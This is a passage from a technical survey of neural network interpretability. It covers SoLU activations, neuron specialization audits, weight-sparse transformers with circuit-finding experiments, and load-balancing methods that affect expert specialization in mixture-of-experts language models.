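SoLU also weakens signals spread over many neurons. The input vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same length. SoLU turns the first into about (1.42, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 71% of its length, and the second into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which keeps only 25%. A feature therefore produces a stronger signal if it has its own neuron, which favors aligning features with neurons during training.

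With SoLU alone, models performed only about as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues recovered the performance by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU. This operation subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Total losses ranged from 1.6 to 3, and with the LayerNorm, a SoLU model's loss was usually within 0.01 of an ordinary model's. Scores on seven sets of test questions were also similar overall, although the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia.

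To measure selectivity, three of the researchers judged 600 neurons, 60 from each of five SoLU models and five ordinary ones, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 passages in which it fired strongly. They called a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and 60% in the SoLU models. In the largest models, with 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of only five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognize in two minutes.

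Competition between neurons probably doesn't explain the whole gain. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

The LayerNorm also cancels part of the competition. SoLU divides all of a layer's activations by the same sum, and the LayerNorm undoes this by rescaling them, so the network computes exactly what it would with *x*e^*x* in place of SoLU. That function still makes strong activations dominate, because it grows much faster than *x*. But the judges looked at activations from before the LayerNorm, where the division can change which passages count as a neuron's strongest firings. Some of the measured gain may therefore not reflect any difference in what the network computes.

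### Features hidden in weak activations

The same rescaling lets the network keep features that SoLU seems to suppress. For example, LayerNorm turns both (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1). A feature spread over many neurons can therefore look weak to a researcher but reach the next layer at full strength, as long as no stronger feature is present.

Elhage and colleagues looked for such features by comparing activations before and after the LayerNorm. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. One researcher sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted this description. Among passages that activated the neuron weakly, unrelated ones were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal, and the researcher knew which group each passage came from, but Elhage and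 colleagues thought the effect was too striking to be an artefact.

This suggests that SoLU aligned some features with neurons and made others harder to see. It also fits the idea that ordinary models depend on superposition, since performance recovered when overlapping features could pass through again. Elhage and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial, and they originally added the LayerNorm to help with activation scale and training.

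They later warned that their measure is a poor guide for designing monosemantic models. It tests whether a neuron has one meaning when it activates strongly, and a network pushed to meet that test can move the neuron's other meanings into weak activations. The judge who was least willing to ignore weak activations found a larger gain, from about 20% to 60%, but that judge also saw only the activations before the LayerNorm.

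SoLU doesn't add neurons, so it can't remove the reason for sharing them when features outnumber neurons.

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) proposes MoE-X, a mixture-of-experts design that addresses both problems, with many neurons in total but few active on each token. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, MoE-X uses wide experts with ReLU neurons and takes sparsity into account when choosing experts. It differs from a standard dense model in width, activation function and routing, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of sparse activity.

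### Specialized neurons without an added limit

If neurons in ordinary models are already specialized, extra limits on activity may be unnecessary. Cammarata argues this from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense language model. A neuron in such a model can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

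The share of poles with one job is higher than the share of neurons with one job. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles have one job in 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons could still have two jobs, one for each sign.

The figure also depends on how much weak activations count. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata treats these weak responses as extensions of the neuron's main function and argues that many activations that seem unrelated are errors by the tool. For instance, some of the *Titanic* neuron's other activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the earlier text.

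The main difficulty is deciding which concepts count as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization and reports seeing it whenever watching neurons develop during training. Watching training is a better test of whether concepts are related than looking for a connection afterwards, because people can find some link between almost any two concepts.

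Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that had supplied famous examples of polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same, 99–100% were. This is closer to a controlled experiment than the audit of Qwen3-32B, and it suggests that poor training can cause much of the apparent mixing. A new activation function could therefore make neurons more interpretable by improving training in general rather than by making activity sparse.

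### Judging neurons by what they do

Shone and Dunlap studied neurons' outputs, which avoids some of the problems with classifying their inputs. An MLP neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. They interpreted these fixed lists and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

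This claim is narrower than saying that 99% of neurons are monosemantic. The neuron that adds the name John in two unrelated contexts has a single output, but it would fail a test based on its inputs. Having one output also doesn't mean that a neuron is solely responsible for anything. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

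In a follow-up, Shone and Dunlap tested whether the interpretations were useful. They chose neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods. The interpretations are therefore unlikely to be only meanings people read into random patterns.

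Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the model activated each neuron and which later parts used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were truly polysemantic, and one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested how well it predicted the neuron's behaviour. A model that read the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely mentions the neuron's topic. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the ablated neuron with this simulation reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. Both tests leave out most of the neuron's weak activations.

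In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared MLP neurons with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activity as a sparse combination of learned features. They found that the neurons were just as sparse a basis. This weakens one reason for replacing neurons with learned features, though a small set of neurons can explain a behaviour even if each neuron also contributes to other behaviours.

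### Whether sparse activity is the cause

These studies don't show that sparse activity is unimportant, because the models' important activity was already sparse, even without an extra penalty or top-*k* limit on their neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their range across the data.

Specialization could also cause sparse activity. A neuron that responds only to Colorado would be inactive on most text, even if nothing limited its activity. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with different limits on activity and measure their neurons in the same way. The SoLU experiment did something like this, but its measure missed weak activations, which could also represent features.

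Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers another explanation for specialized neurons. Linsefors thinks that models store overlapping features in the residual stream rather than in the MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs more compression and overlap in both places would cause too much interference. This resembles Jermyn and colleagues' toy network, in which a compressed input fed a layer with plenty of neurons. If Linsefors is right, neurons can specialize because the model compresses its features elsewhere, and limiting their activity might add little to their specialization.

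### Objections to the claim that neurons are already clean

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image network with ReLU neurons, explanations based on single neurons were less complete and less understandable than those based on principal components, the directions in which activity varies most. So using ReLU was not enough to make neurons the best units for explaining AlexNet. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet, like the original InceptionV1, lacks later improvements that help deep layers learn, but this explanation would need testing.

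*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes other researchers' objections to the broader conclusions of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considered it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work. Hilton's objection could be correct even if every neuron had one job, because knowing each neuron's job doesn't explain how millions of them work together.

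inneratom-ai measured one part of this problem in 23 open models, 17 of them dense. The study found the smallest share of neurons that each model could keep on each token without its loss rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other dense families, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times.

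These counts are consistent with the claim that each neuron has one main job, since a larger model could use more specialized neurons, but they make it harder to follow what the model is doing on any one token. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied also looks less sparse when the count includes an expert that runs on every token. Their rule then keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%, though only 12% are needed if the neurons are ranked together.

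inneratom-ai also found that the router can make neurons in mixture-of-experts models look more selective than they are. Suppose a router sends an expert mostly numbers. The strongest activations of every neuron in that expert will then fall on numbers, even if the neuron would respond just as strongly to other words. In two models, the study replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent specialization therefore came from sorting the tokens into similar groups. The study did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

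## Language models trained with nearly all weights at zero

Limiting activity still lets each neuron connect to thousands of others, so its role can be hard to trace even if it rarely fires. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead. They trained small language models on Python code while holding up to 99.9% of the weights at zero. Each neuron in these models connects to only a few dozen others, compared with thousands in an ordinary model, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). The earlier experiments with small networks penalized each connection, whereas this method fixes the number of nonzero weights.

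### Training within a budget of weights

The models are similar to GPT-2, and most have eight layers. After each ordinary training step, the algorithm keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix, up to a preset budget, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix contains 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the budget is two weights, the algorithm keeps 0.9 and −0.7. The next step updates every weight, including those at zero, so a zeroed weight can return if its update makes it large enough to displace another.

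Each model starts dense, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The limit applies only to nonzero weights, so the researchers could also make a model wider without adding nonzero weights, which leaves fewer of them for each neuron.

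Gao and colleagues also limited activity at many points inside each layer, usually allowing one value in four to be nonzero. The models therefore combine weight sparsity with mild activation sparsity. Some activation sparsity improved the results, but too much made them worse.

One part of the model stays dense, a table that adjusts the prediction for each possible next token according to the current one. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

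### Finding the circuit for one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks to see how a model does something specific. In each task, the model must choose between two possible next tokens. One task is to choose whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, and another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, single numbers inside an attention layer, or the points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

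The search keeps the model's weights fixed and gives each node an adjustable score. It keeps nodes with positive scores and fixes every other node at its average value over the training text. The algorithm adjusts the scores to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes kept. Switching a node on or off provides no useful gradient, so the algorithm uses a smooth approximation when it updates the scores. The target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

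At equal pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense one, averaged across the tasks. The circuits were sufficient to do the task when every other node was fixed at its average value. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were necessary by ablating them and leaving the rest of the model intact, which severely harmed performance on the task.

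### The circuit that closes a string

The clearest circuit, which chooses the closing quotation mark, has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention layer, which copies information between tokens. Each token produces a query, which the layer compares with a key from every earlier token. The layer copies more of an earlier token's value when that token's key matches the query better.

In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both single and double opening quotation marks, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value, so the last token of the string attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The model then predicts the matching closing mark.

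The two neurons and two attention channels connect to the rest of the network through 41 edges, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 can affect what these components do on other text. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the whole training distribution and found that some, but not all, had exactly one meaning.

The other two worked examples are less tidy. One circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, and its main channels have 100 edges. The other determines whether a list is nested inside another list and therefore needs two closing brackets. Its simplified explanation has seven nodes and four edges, but the six channels involved have 283 edges in all, and components that the explanation leaves out have another 1,217.

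The nested-list circuit estimates depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close only one bracket. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a low task loss because the prediction concerned inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

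### Whether the circuits are really smaller

Measuring a circuit's size by its number of edges favours sparse models. Two groups of 20 nodes have 400 edges between them in a dense matrix, but only about four if 1% of the weights are nonzero and randomly placed. A sparse model's circuit could therefore have far fewer edges without having fewer nodes.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this pattern in an image network after removing 70% or 90% of its weights once dense training had finished. The circuits for recognizing particular classes had about a third or a ninth as many weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes (nearly 16% of the network's total instead of 15%). Circuits for different classes overlapped no less than before. The remaining weights were more modular, so this is another case in which modular wiring did not produce separate functions.

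Zhang suggests that a network trained with a limit on nonzero weights can organize its computation around that limit, whereas pruning after training removes weights from a computation that is already organized. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same image network with sparse weights from the start.

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained new sparse language models on simple stories and measured circuit size by counting nodes instead of edges. On two of three tasks, the sparse models' circuits were smaller than the dense model's. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The 16-fold result is therefore probably not just an effect of counting edges, though the benefit varies between tasks.

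Dense models can have small circuits too. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a dense model made verbs agree with their subjects.

### Circuits that the model may not use

A search through thousands of nodes can find a circuit, or set of nodes, that gives the right answers in a different way from the full model. Drori showed this with a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task of predicting "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

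In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. The two people in the prompts used for the search always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when both people had the same gender. The full model answered such prompts correctly 81% of the time, so it must have used a different method.

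Drori points out that these results are evidence against the search method, not against training with sparse weights. Drori also set ablated nodes to zero rather than to their averages, which produced smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test is incomplete. A stricter version, which replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other text, was much harder for their circuits to pass.

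Tests of whether circuits are necessary have also given mixed results. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, trained a sparse model the size of GPT-2 and found circuits for four tasks. On two of the tasks, ablating the circuit hardly reduced performance or even improved it. But they used a simpler method to choose the nodes, and their model had about 32% of its weights nonzero and no limit on activity. Gao and colleagues had found that a method of this general kind produced much larger circuits than learned scores did.

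### Whether the parts are specialized across all text

Even a faithful circuit for closing strings wouldn't show that its parts are used only for that task, since the same neuron could belong to circuits for several tasks.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights on text from a model's whole training distribution, without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short programs to identify those places, using conditions such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

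Each program selected the positions where a weight was supposed to matter. It passed the test if restoring the weight at only those positions undid at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and restoring it only at the other positions undid no more than 25%. A program could select no more than half of all positions.

The researchers repeated the test on ten samples of new text and counted only the weights that passed reliably. These made up 15.0% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' Python model. The share was 9.6% in a sparse model from Drori's study and 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture. It was 0.4% in Pythia-70m, the small dense language model that Golechha and colleagues also used.

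The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, because they share an architecture and training data. It supports the idea that weight sparsity makes individual weights more specialized. Part of the gap could come from measurement, though. A dense model spreads its computation over more weights, so removing one usually has a smaller effect, which is harder to distinguish from noise. Comparing only weights with similar effects gave the same ranking of the models, but the dense models had few weights with large effects.

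Most nonzero weights failed the test even in the sparse models. Some of them may have a single role that the programs couldn't express, since the programs mostly used one token and its neighbours and couldn't describe the meaning of a passage. A weight that passes isn't fully understood either, because its program describes when the weight matters but not what it does.

The study also shows that a specialized neuron can combine several more specialized weights. One neuron in the Python model responds mainly to numbers, but its nine nonzero input weights have separate descriptions, including some for numbers with one, two or three digits.

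### A gradual trade-off

Gao and colleagues found that, in models of a fixed total size, reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved this trade-off, giving both a lower loss and smaller circuits.

They describe a gradual trade-off and report no level of sparsity at which circuits suddenly shrink. This differs from the sharp rise in specialization in Béna and Goodman's two-module networks, but the language models could still have a threshold. Circuit size is averaged over 20 tasks, which could hide abrupt changes in individual tasks. The number of edges also tends to fall with the number of nonzero weights, even if the nodes' functions stay the same.

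Sparser weights didn't improve every measure. Gao and colleagues tested whether each node in a circuit could work with only two values, which would make the node simpler to explain. The results were noisy, but circuits generally did better on this test when the model had more nonzero weights.

Loss also rises smoothly as activity becomes sparser. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small language models with different widths and limits on active neurons. According to the curve they fitted, reducing the limit from 64 active neurons per layer to eight raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider offsets this increase.

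Their models also provide a more direct test of whether sparse activity makes neurons specialize. Another language model wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and used them to identify which passages activated each one. It was right 87% of the time for a model limited to eight active neurons per layer and 67% of the time for a model of the same width with no limit. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. But they tested only this one limit, so the results can't show whether there is a threshold of sparsity at which neurons begin to specialize.

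### The price, and bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is mainly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Training also computes an update for every weight, including those at zero. Some of the wasted computation may be avoidable, since many neurons in the current models never become active.

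Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", learned maps that translate one model's activity into the other's before each attention and MLP layer. They penalized translation errors during training. They also ran hybrids that begin in one model and finish in the other, and trained the hybrids' predictions to be closer to the dense model's.

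A channel in the sparse model encoded the type of quotation mark. In one test, the researchers changed its value from double to single and translated this change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single-quote mark. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was weaker but in the expected direction.

These two examples show that the dense model represents and uses something close to the sparse model's variable. The dense model may not have a specialized neuron for that variable, though, because the translated change can be spread over many neurons.

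Making an existing model sparse can also change how it works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that when further training made GPT-2's attention sparse, the new circuits overlapped with the original ones by only about 40–50%.

Yan and colleagues stay closer to the original model by approximating each of GPT-2's weight matrices as the product of two sparse ones. The values computed between the two matrices serve as new units. After brief fine-tuning, the converted model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for their model trained with sparse weights from the start. Both had about 27 million nonzero weights, and the conversion used less than 1% as much text, not counting GPT-2's original training. Ablating the converted model's circuits harmed performance on all four tasks. But the new units are combinations of GPT-2's neurons, so small circuits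 among them don't imply that the neurons are specialized.

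## Training experiments on load balancing in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few experts for each token, and a router chooses which ones. When training starts, some experts are slightly better than others by chance. The router sends them more tokens, so they learn faster, and the router then sends them even more. Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, describe this as a self-perpetuating cycle. It ends in router collapse, in which a few experts process nearly all the tokens and the others learn almost nothing.

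Uneven use also slows training. Large models keep their experts on different chips, and the next layer can't start until the busiest expert has finished. Designers therefore use load balancing, but it may send a token to a less suitable expert. If so, load balancing could prevent specialization as well as collapse.

### The standard balancing loss

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), an early paper on sparse experts, added a loss that grew with the variation in how many examples each expert received. Giving this loss more weight reduced the load on the busiest expert. The usual loss today is

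balancing loss = *N* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. Training adds a small multiple of this to the ordinary loss.

Suppose there are four experts and each token goes to one of them. If the router uses them evenly, every *f* and *P* is 1/4, and the loss is 4 × (4 × 1/16) = 1. If one expert gets all the tokens and all the router probability, the loss is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. If two experts split both equally, the loss is 2. Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026) point out in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* that when *f* and *P* are equal, the loss is *N* divided by the effective number of experts in use.

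The formula needs both quantities because *f* is a count, which changes in jumps and provides no gradient for training to follow. *P* changes smoothly, and increasing *P*ᵢ raises the loss in proportion to *f*ᵢ, so training pushes *P*ᵢ down most strongly for the busiest experts.

Experts can specialize completely while each receives the same share of tokens. If a quarter of the tokens come from each of four languages and each language has its own expert, the load-balancing loss is 1, the same as if the router assigned tokens at random.

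### Balance within small and large batches

In the language example, the loss is 1 only if it is calculated over text in all four languages. Training divides each batch among many chips, and most software calculates the balancing loss on each chip separately and then averages the results. A chip may hold only a few passages, often from one source. If each of four chips holds text in a different language, a specialized router sends everything on a chip to one expert, so the average loss is 4. The loss for the same routing is 1 when calculated over the whole batch. Calculating the loss on each chip therefore penalizes perfect specialization as heavily as collapse.

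Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, give the general reason, which is that the average of a nonlinear penalty differs from the penalty on the average. Suppose an expert takes every token in a quarter of the small batches and none in the rest. Its average share is 1/4, whose square is 1/16, but the average of its squared shares is 1/4. The difference is the variance of its share across batches, which is high for any expert that handles a single subject. Chen and colleagues instead balanced a running average of the router's probabilities over many batches, and their models performed better than those trained with the standard loss.

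In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the size of the batch over which load is balanced matters. They made the chips share their token counts before calculating the loss, which requires sending only one number per expert. When they had too few chips to process a whole batch at once, they accumulated the counts in a buffer. They measured performance by perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

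| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128, with buffer | 5.862 → 5.779 |

The larger batches also improved specialization, which Qiu and colleagues measured by how often the router selected each expert for tokens from each field. No expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics with local balancing, but many exceeded 0.2 on mathematics with global balancing. Three collections of Chinese text shared many of their heavily used experts, few of which were also used heavily for code. General English text had fewer heavily used experts.

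Models of the same size ran the same number of experts per token under both kinds of balancing, so routing sparsity alone did not determine how much their experts specialized.

A larger batch contains more tokens as well as more subjects, so the improvement might have come from less noisy counts. To rule this out, Qiu and colleagues balanced over a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than a small local batch. In the first setting in the table, this gave a perplexity of 8.041, almost as low as with full global balancing, so the variety of the text mattered much more than the number of tokens.

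Reducing the weight of the local loss to a half or an eighth lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to about 8.155, so it was not a good substitute for balancing over more sequences. In runs of 100,000 steps, balancing over two sequences throughout gave a perplexity of 7.383, and balancing over 512 gave 7.199. Switching from two to 512 after 10,000 steps gave only 7.283, and switching later gave even less improvement. This suggests that the division of labour among experts settles early in training, much as the experts in Chaudhari and colleagues' toy models tended to keep the features they started with.

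With global balancing, individual chips can still receive uneven work, which made each training step of the largest model 5.8% slower. Adding a very weak local loss reduced the slowdown to 2.6% while keeping most of the improvement in perplexity.

These frequencies show which experts receive which tokens, but not what the experts do with them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the specialization more rigorously.

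### A testbed with known domains

Nobody knows which tokens in ordinary training text should share an expert. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages, most of them written in different scripts. Each model had 32 experts and ran four per token, so each language could have four experts of its own.

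They first tested whether this division was useful by building a reference router that reserved four experts for each language. Some tokens, such as digits and punctuation, occur in every language, so the researchers trained a classifier to identify the tokens that clearly belonged to one. Reserving experts for the most distinctive half of the tokens, while letting the rest use any expert, gave a lower loss than any learned router they tested. Reserving experts for all tokens gave a higher loss than learned routing.

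Falke and colleagues then measured two properties of learned routers. Routing purity is the share of an expert's language-specific tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts. An expert that receives all eight languages equally scores 0.125, and one that receives a single language scores 1. Expert utilization is the sum of the experts' shares of tokens, with each share capped at 1/32. It is 1 when all experts receive equal shares, and 0.5 when half the experts divide all the tokens equally.

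The researchers varied the balancing method, its strength and the number of sequences it covered across 98 configurations. When they balanced each sequence separately, weaker balancing increased purity and reduced utilization by a similar amount. When they balanced over more sequences, a router could have both high purity and high utilization. Models with better combinations of the two also had lower loss. The choice among the four balancing methods had little effect compared with the number of sequences.

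This advantage disappeared under strict limits on how many tokens an expert could process on each chip. When the router sent too many tokens to the same expert, the model skipped the excess, which raised the loss more than specialization lowered it. Strong local balancing then gave the lowest loss because it avoided skipping tokens.

The testbed makes it easy to combine balance with specialization, because the languages are easy to tell apart and equally common, so giving each one its own experts produces even use. However, Falke and colleagues also trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on an ordinary mixture of text. Balancing over 64 sequences gave a lower loss than balancing over four, although utilization was about 0.96 in both cases. The largest gains were on specialized text, such as mathematics and scientific papers. This fits the idea that the experts had specialized more, but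 without known domains the researchers could not measure purity directly.

### Balancing without a loss

A balancing loss changes the router's weights, which can interfere with learning to predict text. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) replaced this loss with a bias for each expert. The router adds the bias to the expert's score when choosing experts, but uses the original score to weight the expert's output. After each batch, the algorithm changes each expert's bias by 0.001, lowering it if the expert received more tokens than average and raising it if the expert received fewer.

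Suppose a token scores 0.62 for expert A and 0.60 for expert B, and only one expert runs. If A is overloaded and B underloaded for 11 batches in a row, their adjusted scores become 0.609 and 0.611, so the token moves to B. A token that scores 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B stays with A. The method therefore moves the tokens with the closest scores first, which should help preserve specialization.

Han and Zhong show that this procedure approximately solves an assignment problem, which is to maximize the total score of the chosen experts while giving every expert the same number of tokens. Lowering the bias of an expert in high demand makes it harder to choose. DeepSeek used the method to train its V3 and V4 models.

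Wang and colleagues compared balancing with biases to the standard balancing loss in models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Biases lowered perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger one. With the standard loss, the busiest expert received 72% more tokens than its fair share in the smaller model and 52% more in the larger one. Biases reduced this excess to 4% in both. The experiments measured balance and performance, so they don't show whether the experts specialized more.

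The comparison may also have changed both the balancing method and the amount of text used for balancing. Wang and colleagues defined the standard loss over a single sequence but updated the biases using a whole batch. Qiu and colleagues tested both methods at two scales, and the standard loss did slightly better each time. Balancing over four sequences gave a perplexity of 8.167 with the standard loss and 8.521 with the bias method. Balancing over 512 gave 8.038 and 8.080. Falke and colleagues also found the two methods about equally good when both balanced over the same amount of text.

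A later comparison, in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026), was less favourable to biases. Models with 10.3 billion parameters averaged 64.3% across seven tests when trained with the bias method, compared with 66.3% with the standard loss. The bias method also did worse in smaller models, at both update sizes tested.

Teng and colleagues argue that balance is the wrong target, because an expert can receive its fair share of tokens and still process them badly. They kept the standard balancing loss but gave more weight to the prediction errors of experts with high losses. This raised the average score to 67.7%. They report that experts also became more specialized by domain, so training can strengthen weaker experts without making all the experts alike.

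### Smaller experts and shared experts

Designers can also add shared experts, which run on every token. DeepSeekMoE, a 2024 model, had two shared experts and 64 other small experts, of which six ran on each token. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that without shared experts, several experts may each have to learn the same common knowledge. Shared experts can learn it instead, leaving the others free to specialize.

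Small experts allow more precise combinations. Choosing two experts out of 16 gives 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and choosing eight out of 64 gives more than 4 billion combinations, with about the same amount of computation.

The developers of DeepSeekMoE tested specialization with a form of ablation, excluding the experts that the router ranked highest, according to Falke and colleagues.

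Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, compared ordinary models with ones that had a shared expert. The models with a shared expert had 1% to 3% lower perplexity at three sizes, but they also used bias-based balancing, which may explain part of the difference.

Small experts and shared experts are not enough to produce specialization by subject. All of Qiu and colleagues' models had both, but under local balancing their experts showed little preference for particular subjects.

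### Losses that push experts apart

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, argue that balancing can start another harmful cycle. Balancing sends tokens to experts that don't suit them, so different experts learn from similar tokens and their outputs become more alike. The router then has less basis for choosing one expert over another, so its choices become more uniform, and the experts grow still more alike.

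Guo and colleagues added two losses to break this cycle. One penalizes overlap between the outputs of experts that run on the same token, which pushes those outputs towards being at right angles to each other. The other rewards variation in each expert's routing score across tokens. They used these losses when adapting already trained models to new tasks. Overlap fell by up to 45%, the variance of routing scores rose by more than 150%, and performance improved by up to 24% relative to ordinary balancing.

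The first two results are weak evidence of specialization because the losses directly reward them. Experts can also have outputs at right angles without specializing, since two experts might both run on every kind of text and add different information.

Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch with the same losses, and perplexity rose by 0.16 to 0.26 at every size and in both designs. When they fine-tuned three existing models, the losses raised 18 of 24 test scores, though some of the changes were within the margin of error. The losses may therefore help a model adapt to a narrower task but hinder its initial training.

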